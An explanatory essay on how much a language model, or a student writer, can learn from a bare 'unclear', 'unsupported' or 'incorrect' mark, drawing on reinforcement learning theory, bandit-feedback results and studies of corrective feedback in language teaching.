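# What a model can learn from a bare "unclear" or "unsupported" mark

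## What a bare flag is and how it can teach

Language models write answers, and overseers judge them. An overseer may be a doctor reading a draft, a paid annotator or a second model. The model can use the judgment to revise its answer, or a training process can use it to change how the model writes from then on. In either case, the overseer can write a long comment explaining what is wrong with a passage and how to fix it, or leave a bare flag, which is a single label such as "unclear", "unsupported" or "incorrect", with no explanation.

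The best-known bare flag is probably Wikipedia's "citation needed", which editors attach to statements that lack a source. In February 2019 more than 350,000 articles had at least one, according to *Citation Needed* (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019). The tag has an optional field for a reason. Redi and colleagues collected the text of that field from more than 200,000 tags to learn why editors ask for citations, but had to leave it out of their analysis because editors had often used the field for a date, a broken link or a very general remark. Many editors therefore left what was effectively a bare flag, even though they could have given a reason.

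A bare flag is attractive because it is quick to give. For *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues trained annotators to judge whether sources supported what models wrote. In a pilot, the annotators had to justify every rating in writing, and they took 375 seconds on average to rate an answer from a question-answering system. When they no longer had to write justifications, the average fell to 137 seconds. Practice explains some of that drop, but Rashkin and colleagues attribute most of it to the time saved on typing.

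Whoever receives a bare flag has to work out the missing explanation. Suppose a model writes a 40-sentence report on a drug, and the overseer marks only sentence 17, "The drug works better in older patients", as "unsupported".

### How explicit a mark can be

For decades, language teachers have sorted their marks by how explicit they are, and their scale fits models with little change. In *A typology of written corrective feedback types*, Ellis (2009) shows several ways to correct a learner's story that begins "A dog stole bone from butcher". The teacher can put a cross in the margin beside the line, show exactly where words are missing, write the code "art." (for "article") above those places, add a note on when English nouns need "a", or write in the missing words. Teaching advice from TESL Ontario, an association of English teachers, includes an even less explicit mark, just a count of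 the mistakes, written in the margin. The writing teacher Richard Haswell's marginal checks are also near the less explicit end of the scale.

| Kind of mark | On the learner's sentence | On the medical report |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole answer | "Contains errors" | "Contains an unsupported claim" |
| Localised flag | A mark at each gap | "Unsupported", beside sentence 17 |
| Coded flag | "art." at each gap | "Unsupported: source does not match", beside sentence 17 |
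| Critique | A note that a noun needs "a" at its first mention | "The trial you cite gives one average for all ages, so it cannot show a difference between them" |
| Supplied correction | "A dog stole a bone from a butcher" | "The trial did not report results by age" |

A verdict on the whole answer and a localised flag are both bare flags. A coded flag adds a label for the kind of fault, chosen from a fixed list, and a critique adds sentences in the overseer's own words.

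The difference between a localised flag and a coded one is a matter of degree. "Unsupported" rules out a spelling mistake, so in a sense it is a code too, but it doesn't indicate how the support fails. Ellis faces the same problem with grammar, where a teacher can use one code for all articles or separate codes for "a" and "the".

Marks also don't fit neatly on a single scale from bare to detailed. *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (2024) describes feedback that gives an error's position, type and severity. xCOMET, one of the automatic checkers in that work, supplies position and severity but not type, so a model that receives its flag still has to infer what kind of error it is.

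### "Unclear", "unsupported" and "incorrect"

An overseer who marks a sentence "unclear" is reporting that a reader could not tell what it means. "Unsupported" means that a claim lacks sufficient evidence. "Incorrect" means that the claim is false, whatever evidence the writer offers.

A sentence can be unclear, unsupported or incorrect without being either of the other two. Rashkin and colleagues give a made-up conversation in which a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "the band was The Beatles". Harrison's band was the Beatles, so the reply isn't false, but it is unclear because nobody has mentioned a band and the reader cannot tell what the reply refers to. "Aspirin lowers fever" is clear and true, but it is unsupported if its footnote cites a paper about strokes. If a reference book misprints a 5 mg dose as 50 mg, a report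 that copies the misprint and cites the book is clear and fully supported by its source but dangerously incorrect.

Rashkin and colleagues built their procedure around "unclear" and "unsupported" and deliberately left out "incorrect". An annotator first reads the model's text without its source and answers whether all of it is interpretable. The annotator sees the source only if the answer is yes, and then judges whether it would be accurate to put "according to the source" in front of the text, regardless of whether the source is right.

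The two ratings differed sharply. A small version of T5, a Google language model, answered questions from a document without task-specific training. Annotators could interpret only 43.0% of its answers, but the document supported 82.6% of the ones they could interpret. On a different set of conversations, a T5 model trained on that kind of dialogue scored 98.4% for interpretability and 39.8% for support. The tasks differed, so these scores don't fairly compare the two models, but a good score on one label is clearly weak evidence of a good score on the other. The human-written replies in the second set were all interpretable, but the source supported only 15.6% of them.

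The source was hidden at first because readers who can see it tend to fill gaps in the text and become forgiving about clarity. An "unclear" mark also seems to depend more on the reader than an "unsupported" mark does. When two of the researchers rated 50 news summaries, their verdicts matched individual annotators' 60% of the time on interpretability and 86% of the time on support.

In practice overseers often blur the labels. CAPipedia's *Template:Clarify/doc*, a page of editing advice modelled on Wikipedia's, reserves "clarification needed" for wording that is hard to understand and points editors elsewhere for sourcing problems. Yet it lists "citation needed" among the tags for dubious information, as if a missing source were already a reason for doubt. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to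 use a single mark for "incorrect or unverifiable facts". That was reasonable for their task, where the model had to answer from supplied passages, but it means that false claims and true claims missing from the passages get the same mark.

### What might be wrong with sentence 17

Even a correct label on the right sentence can fit several different problems. The medical report may cite no source for sentence 17, or it may cite one that says something else, for instance that older patients took their pills more reliably. The underlying trial may have enrolled patients of all ages without separating them by age, in which case it cannot show a difference between old and young. Or the problem may be the word "better", which the report never defines. It could mean lower blood pressure, fewer deaths or milder side effects, and the source might support only one of these.

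Each cause needs its own fix. If the report has no source, the model should find one. If the trial lumped all ages together, no rewording will make it support the comparison, so the model has to find another trial or drop the claim. Carefully defining "better" won't help when the source is about pill-taking. A different overseer could just as easily have marked an undefined "better" as "unclear". CAPipedia asks editors to add a brief reason to their tags because the next editor may not be able to see the fault.

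The 39 unmarked sentences are not much of a guide either, because the overseer may have found them sound or may never have checked them. In *Marking students' written work*, a guide for language tutors, Nott doubts that marking every page of a long project gives a student many more usable suggestions than marking 10 to 20% of it. If a tutor marks only that much, the student can't assume that an unmarked page is good.

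### Two routes from a flag to better writing

In the simpler route, the model reads the flag. Software adds the report and the overseer's "unsupported" mark to the conversation, and the model rewrites the report. Its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to text, do not change, so the flag has no effect after the conversation ends unless someone has saved it.

In the other route, a training algorithm uses the flag to change the model's weights. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and the algorithm makes the kinds that score well more likely. The score for each complete answer is called the reward. People cannot score every answer in a long training run, so developers often train a reward model, a separate model that predicts, as a number, what overseers would think of an answer. The reward model usually learns from preference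 labels, which annotators create by picking the better of two answers to the same question. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the whole procedure, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Flags can replace preference labels. Wu and colleagues had annotators mark the faulty stretches of an answer, then trained one reward model for each kind of fault. They compare this method with an ordinary reward model, using a two-sentence answer about boiling water at high altitude. The first sentence wrongly states that water takes longer to boil there, and the second correctly states that it boils at a lower temperature. The ordinary model gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35, while their factuality model gives the false sentence −0.5 and the true one +0.5. For the medical report, the ordinary method would lower the single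 score for all 40 sentences because of a fault in sentence 17.

A model that learns this way receives only a number and never reads the word "unsupported". Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that this number may amount to a single bit per attempt.

### Repair and carry-over

Suppose the model finds a trial that does compare age groups and rewrites sentence 17 to match its results. This is repair, because it makes the flagged text sound. Carry-over occurs when the model later writes about a different drug and, without being flagged, checks whether the trial separated old patients from young ones before comparing them.

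Marking errors can help students revise a text without helping them make fewer errors in the next one. In *Error correction, revision, and learning* (Truscott and Hsu, 2008), students wrote a story in class and revised it at the next meeting. Half of them had their errors underlined, with no codes or comments, and they did significantly better at the revision than the other half. A week later everyone wrote a new story, and the change in error rate from the first story was virtually identical in the two groups.

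Giving students more help in the marks made little difference to the results. *The revision and transfer effects of direct and indirect comprehensive corrective feedback* (Karim and Nassaji, 2020) compared underlining, underlining with a hint about the error, and full correction over three rounds of writing and revising. All three helped students revise, but the effects on new writing were largely non-significant. The study had only 53 students in four groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. *Effects of direct and indirect comprehensive corrective feedback on non-grammatical accuracy* (Karim, 2024) examined errors such as spelling and word choice in a study of the same design and size. Underlining alone and full correction both improved revisions, but no kind of mark significantly improved new writing.

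Carry-over can also happen without repair. Ellis describes an experiment by Sheen (2007), who asked students to study corrections to their use of "a" and "the" without revising anything. They used articles more accurately in new writing, and two weeks later the students who had also received explanations were ahead of those with corrections alone. Both groups had much more to go on than a bare flag. In reinforcement learning, carry-over normally happens without repair, because the algorithm adjusts the weights and moves on to other attempts without revising the flagged one.

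Song and colleagues had a language model answer, read a written critique and answer again, and they rewarded both answers. Its second answers improved, but on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars the improvement carried over little to its first answers. It solved only 35.2% of these puzzles at the first try, against 37.3% for a model trained on rewards alone, without critiques. On another task, with grids of zeros and ones, training with critiques did raise first-try accuracy, from 12.5% to 95.0%. To get a similar rise on the truth-teller puzzles, Song and colleagues had to train the model to produce its revised answers from the original question, with no critique in view. First-try accuracy then reached 80.2%.

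## How much information a flag carries

The "single bit" that Song and colleagues mention is an exact unit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand, as with a coin toss. Two such answers can pick out one of four possibilities, and three can pick out one of eight. In general, picking one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits.

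Most flags are less evenly balanced than a coin. Suppose an overseer marks a tenth of a model's reports "contains an unsupported claim". The mark is a surprise when it comes, and it carries log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The other nine reports in ten pass, which the model could have guessed, so each pass carries only 0.15 bits. The average over all the reports is 0.47 bits. Information theorists call this average the entropy of the label. For a label that comes up with probability p, it is

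H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the overseer flags half the reports. It falls to 0.08 bits when the overseer flags 1% or 99% of them, and to zero when the overseer flags them all.

A localised flag can carry much more. If exactly one of the 40 sentences in the medical report is faulty, and each is equally likely to be, a flag on sentence 17 carries log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. If the overseer also chooses one of eight equally likely causes from a list, such as "no source" or "source does not match", that choice adds 3 bits. These figures assume that the model has no prior evidence favouring any sentence or cause. If it had already assigned sentence 17 a 50% chance of being faulty, the flag on that sentence would carry only 1 bit.

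Critiques can carry even more information. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of ways to retrain models with less compute, estimates that ordinary training text gives a language model around 1 bit per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, an 18-word critique of sentence 17 carries roughly 20 bits, though some of them reflect only the choice of wording.

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2026) shows how different faults can receive the same score. In its example, a model solving 2x + 5 = 13 might write 2x = 13 + 5 or jump straight to x = 3 without showing any algebra. Both steps score 0.2, although they need different fixes. The paper argues that a score cannot give more guidance than its entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a yes/no score. It also argues, less convincingly, that a single number has too few dimensions to describe a chain of reasoning. A scorer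 could reserve 0.2 for sign errors and 0.3 for missing steps, and a model that knew this code could tell them apart.

### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning can't exploit a code like that, because the algorithm uses the reward only to set how strongly it encourages or discourages an attempt. The usual algorithms for language models, policy gradient methods, compute after each attempt the small change to all the weights that would make that attempt more likely. They then multiply this change by the attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward was above or below the average for attempts at the same problem.

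Thinking Machines Lab derives a limit from this multiplication. The direction depends on the attempt and the current weights, so the overseer's judgment affects the update only through the advantage. An update therefore can't carry more information about the overseer's standards than the advantage does, which is at most log₂ B bits if the advantage can take B different values. This limit is O(1) bits per attempt, meaning it doesn't grow with the attempt's length. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers token by token, supplies information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

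One of the lab's training runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A very small part of a model should be able to hold that much information. The lab tested this with LoRA, which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. On a model with 8 billion adjustable numbers, a rank-1 adapter, the smallest standard size, has 3 million. It learned as well as full fine-tuning, which adjusts all 8 billion.

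The result is consistent with the one-bit argument but doesn't prove it. A small adapter may be enough because the model needs only a small change, however much information each attempt supplies. The 320,000 bits are also a maximum. If the model had solved a tenth of its attempts throughout, the rewards would have carried about 150,000 bits. When all 32 attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The lab suggests the limit may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that trained the model to predict what it would observe might learn more from each attempt.

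### Searching for the right answer

A fraction of a bit can greatly change how long a learner has to search. One example is a task with L steps and S options at each step, where only one sequence of choices is right. A combination lock with five dials of ten digits is such a task, with L = 5 and S = 10.

If the overseer answers each failed attempt with "incorrect", the learner rules out only that combination. There are S^L combinations, so an unlucky learner has to try all 100,000. If the overseer instead flags the first wrong dial, the learner can leave the earlier dials alone and turn the flagged one to a digit it hasn't tried there. Each dial has nine wrong digits, so the learner fails at most 9 × 5 = 45 times, and in general fewer than S × L times. If the overseer also supplies the right digit, the learner corrects one dial after each failure and fails at most L times.

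| Feedback after a failure | Search grows with | Most failures on the lock | Information after the first guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | S^L | 99,999 | 0.0002 bits |
| Flag on the first wrong dial | S × L | 45 | 0.5 bits |
| Right digit for that dial | L | 5 | 3.7 bits |
| Whole combination | constant | 1 | 16.6 bits |

The last column shows why guessing with only the bare verdict is so slow. A random first guess is wrong 99,999 times in 100,000, so being told "incorrect" adds almost no information. The position of the first wrong dial is much less predictable, so it carries nearly 3,000 times as much information.

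*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) proves the general forms of all four results. It measures difficulty by the longest series of attempts in which each attempt's reward could still be in doubt after feedback on all the earlier ones. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the argument to justify Critique-GRPO, the paper's method of training a model on critiques as well as rewards.

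The argument depends on the strong assumption that exactly one sequence is right, whereas a medical report can be sound in many ways. It also depends on the overseer's flags always being correct and the learner always understanding them. A flag on the first wrong dial also shows that every earlier dial is right, but a flag on sentence 17 of a report may not mean that anyone checked the first 16. Losing that information matters little for the lock, because a flag on any wrong dial still rules out one digit, and the limit is still 45 failures. It matters more in a proof, where whether step 4 is right can depend on steps 1 to 3.

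The least realistic assumption is that the learner doesn't know which options are more likely. A trained language model has usually narrowed them down. If it has two plausible options at each of the five steps, and one of them is right, it will fail at most 31 times with a bare verdict and at most 5 times with a flag on the first wrong step. Adding the correction to the flag doesn't help, because if one of two options is wrong, the other must be right.

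Zhang, Zhang and colleagues accept that a bare "incorrect" leaves the worst case at S^L. They say it still lets the model prune the search by a constant factor, but their proof doesn't derive that factor. They also class the sentence "The generated solution is incorrect" as more informative than a reward of zero, although it contains no more information. Any pruning has to come from what the model can work out by rereading its failed attempt.

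If a lock gives no clues, a learner who hears only "incorrect" cannot avoid the long search. Other tasks may be easier than the theory suggests. Xu and colleagues point out that their measure can be infinite for a task that is trivial in practice, such as one where the feedback states the best action but does not reveal the other actions' rewards.

### The price of hearing only "wrong"

Learning theorists have studied a similar gap since the 1990s, for learners that classify a stream of items. In each round, the learner sees an item and guesses which of k labels it has. *A note on the price of bandit feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (2021) describes two versions of this game. In the standard version, the learner then receives the right label, while in the bandit version it finds out only whether its guess was right. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where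 a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays. The price of bandit feedback is the factor by which the worst-case number of mistakes goes up in the bandit version.

Suppose a model has to guess which of the eight possible causes of an "unsupported" flag applies to sentence 17. It will make at most one mistake if the overseer names the correct cause after a wrong guess, but it may make as many as seven if the overseer only replies "wrong".

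When a learner has to work out a general rule over a long series of items, being told only whether each answer is right can lead to more mistakes than being told the correct label. *Structural Results About On-Line Learning Models with and Without Queries* (Auer and Long, 1999) shows that, for any such task with k possible labels, the worst-case number of mistakes grows by a factor of at most the order of k log k. *New bounds on the price of bandit feedback* (Long, 2017) tightens this to about k ln k, which some tasks reach. For eight labels, that is a factor of about 17.

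Those results are for learners that choose their guesses by a fixed rule. The theory assumes an opponent who picks the items, and an opponent who can predict the next guess can make sure it is wrong. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) proves that a learner who guesses partly at random can limit the increase in mistakes to a factor on the order of k, and that for some tasks no learner can do better. Such a learner is probably the closer comparison for language models, which usually choose their words with some randomness. With two labels, there are no extra mistakes, since "wrong" identifies the other label.

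The factor of 8 or 17 is consistent with the lock's 99,999 failures, though it is much smaller. If the whole combination counts as one label, then k is 100,000, and hearing only "incorrect" turns one mistake into 99,999. Flagging the dial splits one question with 100,000 possible answers into five questions with ten answers each. Auer and Long concluded that learning from weaker and more realistic feedback is not much harder than learning from richer feedback. For a bare flag, their conclusion is reassuring only when there are few alternatives to what the overseer flagged.

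### Selecting what is already known

The number of bits in a flag limits how much a model can learn from it, but doesn't measure how useful that information is. If an overseer attached a random 40-digit number to every flag, each flag would carry another 133 bits without teaching the model anything useful.

One label in a pair can carry more information than the other. Xu and colleagues describe a game in which a learner bets on a coin that never lands heads, lands heads a tenth of the time, or lands heads half the time. If the learner bets on heads, the reply "match" rules out the coin that never lands heads, but "miss" rules out none of the three. If "miss" comes with a comment that the coin seems tail-heavy, the learner has reason to drop the fair coin.

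A single-bit flag helps a model most when the model can already fix the problem. Suppose a model has learned from medical papers that a trial without results by age can't compare age groups, but it writes sentence 17 anyway because confident summaries are common in its training text. The flag "unsupported" may be enough to shift it from the confident habit to the cautious one, because the overseer is selecting a behavior the model has already learned.

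Another model may need information about a particular trial that it has never come across, and a bare flag can't supply it. The trial's eight-digit registration number alone would take 27 bits, and its results would take many more.

Erez et al. (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, studied learners that start with a fixed set of candidate rules and hear only "right" or "wrong". They counted how many more mistakes a learner makes than the best rule in its set. When the set is moderately small, the number of extra mistakes grows with the number of rules plus the square root of the number of rounds. With 20 rules and 10,000 rounds, that is roughly 120 extra mistakes (ignoring constants and logarithms), however many labels there are. A learner that starts with a few good rules can therefore do well with only right-or-wrong feedback.

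*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model improved at mathematics when reinforcement learning trained an adapter with only 13 adjustable numbers, or 26 bytes. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 7.6 billion weights, all of which stayed frozen. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, rose from 76% to 91%, and reached 95% with 120 adjustable numbers.

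In that experiment the model went through a set of 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem every time. The rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 trained numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold only 208. That is 26 bytes, about the length of a short phrase and far too little to encode the skill of arithmetic. The skill must already have been in the frozen weights, and training found values for the 13 numbers that brought it out.

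The size of the gain is less certain, because another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%, using a figure from a different team's evaluation. Results on harder tests are stronger evidence that the effect is real. Training 13 numbers on more difficult problems raised the model's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen needed fewer adjustable numbers than Meta's Llama models, and suggest that it may have seen similar problems in its original training. That would make the result less impressive as learning, but it would be expected if the rewards were selecting skills the model already had.

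Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with adapters this small, although a worked answer contains far more information than a yes/no reward. It reached 83% with 13 adjustable numbers and only 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues think this is because most of the information in a worked answer is irrelevant to getting the problem right. A model trained to reproduce the answer has to copy its phrasing and layout along with its reasoning, because nothing marks which parts matter. Yes/no rewards for k attempts at a problem carry at most k bits, but all of them concern success. Over many attempts, whatever helps is repeatedly associated with high rewards, while the effects of incidental wording tend to cancel out.

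This seems a good explanation of how so little information can change a model so much, though the experiment doesn't settle it. The supervised model trained on answers it hadn't written, while the reinforcement learning model trained on its own attempts. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently. The explanation also depends on the rewards being right. If an overseer consistently approves of confident but unsupported claims, the same few bits will reinforce those claims just as efficiently.

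Selection also requires a mix of good and bad attempts. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at each of many reports, and the overseer flags every attempt that compares age groups without evidence. If the model writes the cautious version half the time, nearly every set of 32 contains both kinds, and the algorithm can favour the good ones. If it writes the cautious version once in a thousand attempts, about 97 sets in 100 contain only failures, and the model learns nothing from them.

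## What student writers do with a mark and no explanation

Students also make mistakes that they already know how to fix. Richard Haswell, who taught writing at an American university, built a marking method around those mistakes and described it in *Minimal Marking* (1983). For each surface error, such as a misspelling or a missing comma, he put one check in the margin beside the line and left the text itself unmarked. He then returned the papers and gave grades only after the students had tried to find and correct the errors in the checked lines.

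In one set of papers, 24 students corrected 245 of the 401 errors Haswell had marked with a check, or 61.1%. New writing seemed to improve too. Across three of his classes, surface errors fell from 4.6 to 2.2 per 100 words over a semester.

Haswell had no control group, so we can't tell how much of that drop came from the checks and how much from a semester of writing practice. The 61.1% has a similar weakness, because students who reread an unmarked paper would also catch some of their errors. He conjectured that checks might also work for "unsupported generalities", which would make his method similar to the flag on sentence 17. But his counts cover surface errors, and comments on meaning and argument are harder to act on. Teachers liked the method anyway, and Haswell (2006) wrote that it was still widely used after nearly 25 years.

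### Where the error is and what kind it is

*Error Feedback in L2 Writing Classes* (Ferris and Roberts, 2001) includes the comparison that Haswell lacked. Students writing in English as a second language had 50 minutes to write an essay in class and later got 20 minutes to correct it. One group received no marks and corrected 18% of its errors. A second group, whose errors were underlined, corrected 60%. A third group corrected 64%. Its errors were underlined and also coded as one of five broad types (verbs, nouns, articles, word choice and sentence structure). Underlining added 42 percentage points, and the codes added another four, which was not a statistically significant difference.

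Foin and Lange (2007), in *Generation 1.5 Writers' Success in Correcting Errors*, studied a more ordinary situation, in which 58 students at the University of California, Davis, each drafted an analytical essay at home, got it back with marks and revised it. The students had mostly gone to school in the United States and spoke English well, but had received little formal teaching in it as a second language. The instructor was supposed to underline every error and add a code, such as "vt" for verb tense, but she missed some errors, put the wrong code on others and sometimes wrote in the correct wording herself. Foin and Lange tracked what happened to 1,891 errors of eight kinds.

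| Instructor's mark | Errors corrected, all kinds | Errors corrected, word choice only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 of 346 (32.4%) | 44 of 126 (34.9%) |
| Underline and right code | 996 of 1,293 (77.0%) | 331 of 466 (71.0%) |
| Underline and wrong code | 105 of 129 (81.4%) | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |
| Underline and correct wording | 93 of 116 (80.2%) | 78 of 99 (78.8%) |

The students did at least as well with the wrong code as with the right one. Foin and Lange warn against concluding that the students relied mostly on the underline and largely ignored the code. The difference between right and wrong codes was not statistically significant, and many of the wrong codes were nearly right. For example, the instructor sometimes marked a verb tense error as a verb form error, which still drew attention to the verb. A code that sent students looking for a spelling mistake might have led to worse corrections.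 The students corrected six of the seven errors that had an underline and no code, but seven errors are too few to show much.

It is also surprising that supplying the correct wording helped so little. The instructor did this mostly for word choice (99 of the 116 cases), apparently because she expected students to struggle with it, so the fairer comparison is within word choice. There, supplying the wording raised the success rate from 71.0% to 78.8%, which means students still failed to fix about a fifth of the errors when given the answer.

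The 32.4% for unmarked errors may be a little low as a baseline, because a student whose draft is covered in marks may reasonably take an unmarked sentence as approved. Foin and Lange had no group whose essays went entirely unmarked, so they can't rule this out. They did look closely at the errors the instructor had missed and found nothing unusual about them, so those errors probably weren't especially hard to correct. They also pooled all the errors as if one student had made them, so the students who made the most errors have the most influence on the percentages.

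Time probably explains some of the gap between the 77% at Davis and the 64% that Ferris and Roberts found for coded errors. The Davis students could use dictionaries and grammar books at home, and they had spent the term learning what the codes meant.

Codes seem to matter more to students who haven't yet learned the categories. Mann and Fujieda (1996), in *The Effectiveness of Teacher Input for Self-Editing among EFL/ESL Writers*, gave 47 Japanese medical students three passages of about 40 words, each with seven errors. In one passage, the students knew only that there were seven errors to find. Another had the errors underlined, and the third had them underlined and coded. The students took the test at the start and end of a one-semester writing course, with scores out of 14.

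| Help given | Start of course | End of course |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors only | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Underlines | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| Underlines and codes | 11.9 | 12.8 |

Adding codes to underlines raised scores by 1.7 points at the start but by only 0.5 at the end. The teachers had used the same codes on every composition, and the students had memorised them, so they could increasingly supply the code for themselves. The comparison between underlines and codes is fair because the two classes swapped passages. But the passage with no underlines was always the same, and it may have been harder.

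Haswell's checks showed only which line an error was in, so they were less precise than an underline, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Robb, Ross and Shortreed (1986), in *Salience of Feedback on Error and Its Effect on EFL Writing Quality*, compared four kinds of marking that differed in how plainly they pointed to errors. Lee (2003), in *How Do Hong Kong English Teachers Correct Errors in Writing?*, reports that in that study it made no difference whether the marks showed exactly where the errors were. In an earlier experiment, Lee had planted errors in a newspaper article, and students who saw the errors underlined corrected more of them than students who knew only which lines contained errors. The two results may be compatible, since the 1986 study assessed later compositions, while Lee measured corrections to the marked text.

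A precise mark is useful only if it points to a real error. Lee asked 58 Hong Kong teachers to mark the same 181-word essay, and about 40% of their marks were unnecessary. These marks changed the student's style or meaning, or "corrected" something that was already right. Six teachers, for instance, marked a tense error in a verb that had none. Only 3 or 4% of the marks were on a real error but gave the wrong correction or code, so these teachers had much more trouble choosing what to mark than naming the fault.

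### The dispute over later writing

Correcting a marked draft repairs that draft, but language teachers have disagreed since 1996 about whether marks also improve a student's next piece of writing. That year, John Truscott argued that teachers should stop correcting grammar in students' writing altogether.

Wallis, Jones and Xu (2014) summarise Truscott's reasons. Learners pick up grammar in a fairly fixed order, so a correction is wasted if it concerns a form they aren't ready for. A student may also learn to state a rule without being able to use it when writing, which Truscott called pseudo-learning. He further argued that people notice errors by intuition, because something sounds wrong, but correct them by consciously applying what they know.

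If that is right, it is a serious problem for bare marks. An underline shows the student where the error is, so the student practises only correcting it. On the next essay, which nobody has marked, the student also has to find the errors. Sometimes even correcting them takes little thought. Bankier points out that when a teacher marks every missing article, a student can insert "a" or "the" each time without asking why the noun needs one.

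Dana Ferris replied in 1999 that Truscott had defined error correction too loosely and that at least some students benefit from it. She later called the evidence inconclusive and asked for longer studies with proper control groups. John Bitchener's 2008 experiment, one of several that followed, focused on how 75 students at two language schools in New Zealand used "a" and "the". Students who received feedback used these articles more accurately than the control group and were still ahead two months later. Bitchener showed these students the correct forms and gave some of them explanations, so his result supports correction in general more than it supports bare marks.

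In *The Effectiveness of Error Correction*, Truscott objects that such experiments are too far from normal writing. They use a simple point of grammar and an exercise designed to elicit it, and they usually test students on the same exercise. He wants to know whether correction helps people write accurately when they are thinking about what they want to say.

### What the pooled results show

Researchers have tried to settle the dispute with meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. They usually express the benefit as d, the average score of the corrected group minus that of the uncorrected group, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If d is 0.5, the average corrected student did better than about 69% of the uncorrected group. A negative d means the corrected students did worse on average.

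Estimates of how much correction helps students vary widely. Truscott cites a survey of 18 meta-analyses on spoken and written correction whose average effects ran from −0.155, his own figure from 2007, to 1.16, from Russell and Spada in 2006. Much of the gap comes from which studies each of them counted. Russell and Spada included three studies of repair, with effects of 1.25, 1.98 and 2.18, none of which tested new writing. Truscott also reports that they entered one study's −0.74 as +0.74. His own average comes from only five studies that compared corrected and uncorrected students, and he says he wrote his review to show that correction doesn't work.

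He does point out that in Kang and Han's (2015) meta-analysis, which found an average effect of 0.54 for written correction, effects got smaller as students received more correction over a longer period. If correction worked well, one would expect them to grow. However, the longer studies also tended to use more realistic writing, so the smaller effects may come from harder tests.

The most useful meta-analysis for judging bare marks is Brown, Liu and Norouzian (2023), listed in TodoELE's *Bibliografía*. It began with 52 studies that had control groups, and it grouped results by test delay and type of mark. Much of the benefit lasted, with an average effect of 0.71 on immediate tests and 0.47 at the longest delays.

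| Kind of mark | Average effect | 95% range for the average |
|---|---|---|
| Location only | 0.53 | 0.14 to 0.92 |
| Location and code | 0.48 | 0.28 to 0.69 |
| Explanation of the rule | 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.91 |
| Correct wording | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.66 |
| Correct wording and explanation | 0.72 | 0.40 to 1.05 |

On these figures, marking only the location of an error helped later writing about as much as supplying the correct wording. Supplying the correct wording with an explanation had the highest average, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

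The underlying effects of location-only marks varied from study to study with a standard deviation of 0.68, against 0.26 for coded marks. If the effects of location-only marks follow a bell curve, these marks would do no good, or some harm, in about one setting out of five. A teacher who adds codes may get much the same average benefit with less risk of getting none.

Marking fewer kinds of error also seems to help. Studies in which teachers marked one kind averaged 0.70, compared with 0.34 when they marked every kind. This supports part of Truscott's complaint, since he considers the focused studies artificial. Still, 0.34 is a small benefit, and its range of 0.10 to 0.59 is entirely above zero. Haswell's decision to hold back the grade may have been sensible too. Studies with ungraded writing averaged 0.47 and those with graded writing 0.26, although their ranges also overlap.

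Studies still disagree about whether students learn more when teachers supply the correction than when they only mark the error. In *Effectiveness of teachers' direct and indirect written corrective feedback provision strategies* (2024), an experiment with new university students in Ethiopia, students whose teachers only marked errors did better on two later tests than students who got no feedback, and students who saw the corrections did best. Karim and Nassaji found little carry-over from either kind of feedback. *The immediate and delayed effects of direct versus indirect written corrective feedback* (Uludağ, 2025) describes the findings for complicated grammar as inconsistent. On average, bare marks probably produce some carry-over, but nobody can yet reliably predict which classes will benefit.

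### Errors a bare mark can reach

In the Davis essays, students corrected one of 18 unmarked errors in conditional sentences, such as "if a different racial group was to use the same term". When the instructor underlined and coded such errors, they corrected 16 of 21. The numbers are small, but they suggest that most students knew how to form the sentence correctly and hadn't noticed the error. Among the coded errors, students corrected errors of number, such as "untrue distortion" for "untrue distortions", most often, at 89.3%. Foin and Lange attribute this to the student only having to add or remove an "s".

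A word choice error has many more possible corrections, and no rule determines the right one. A student who wrote "declaration" instead of "dedication" has to find the replacement among thousands of words. Marks still helped a great deal, since students corrected 71.0% of coded word choice errors, but this was the lowest rate among the eight kinds of error. Foin and Lange recommend supplying the word when a student can't find it.

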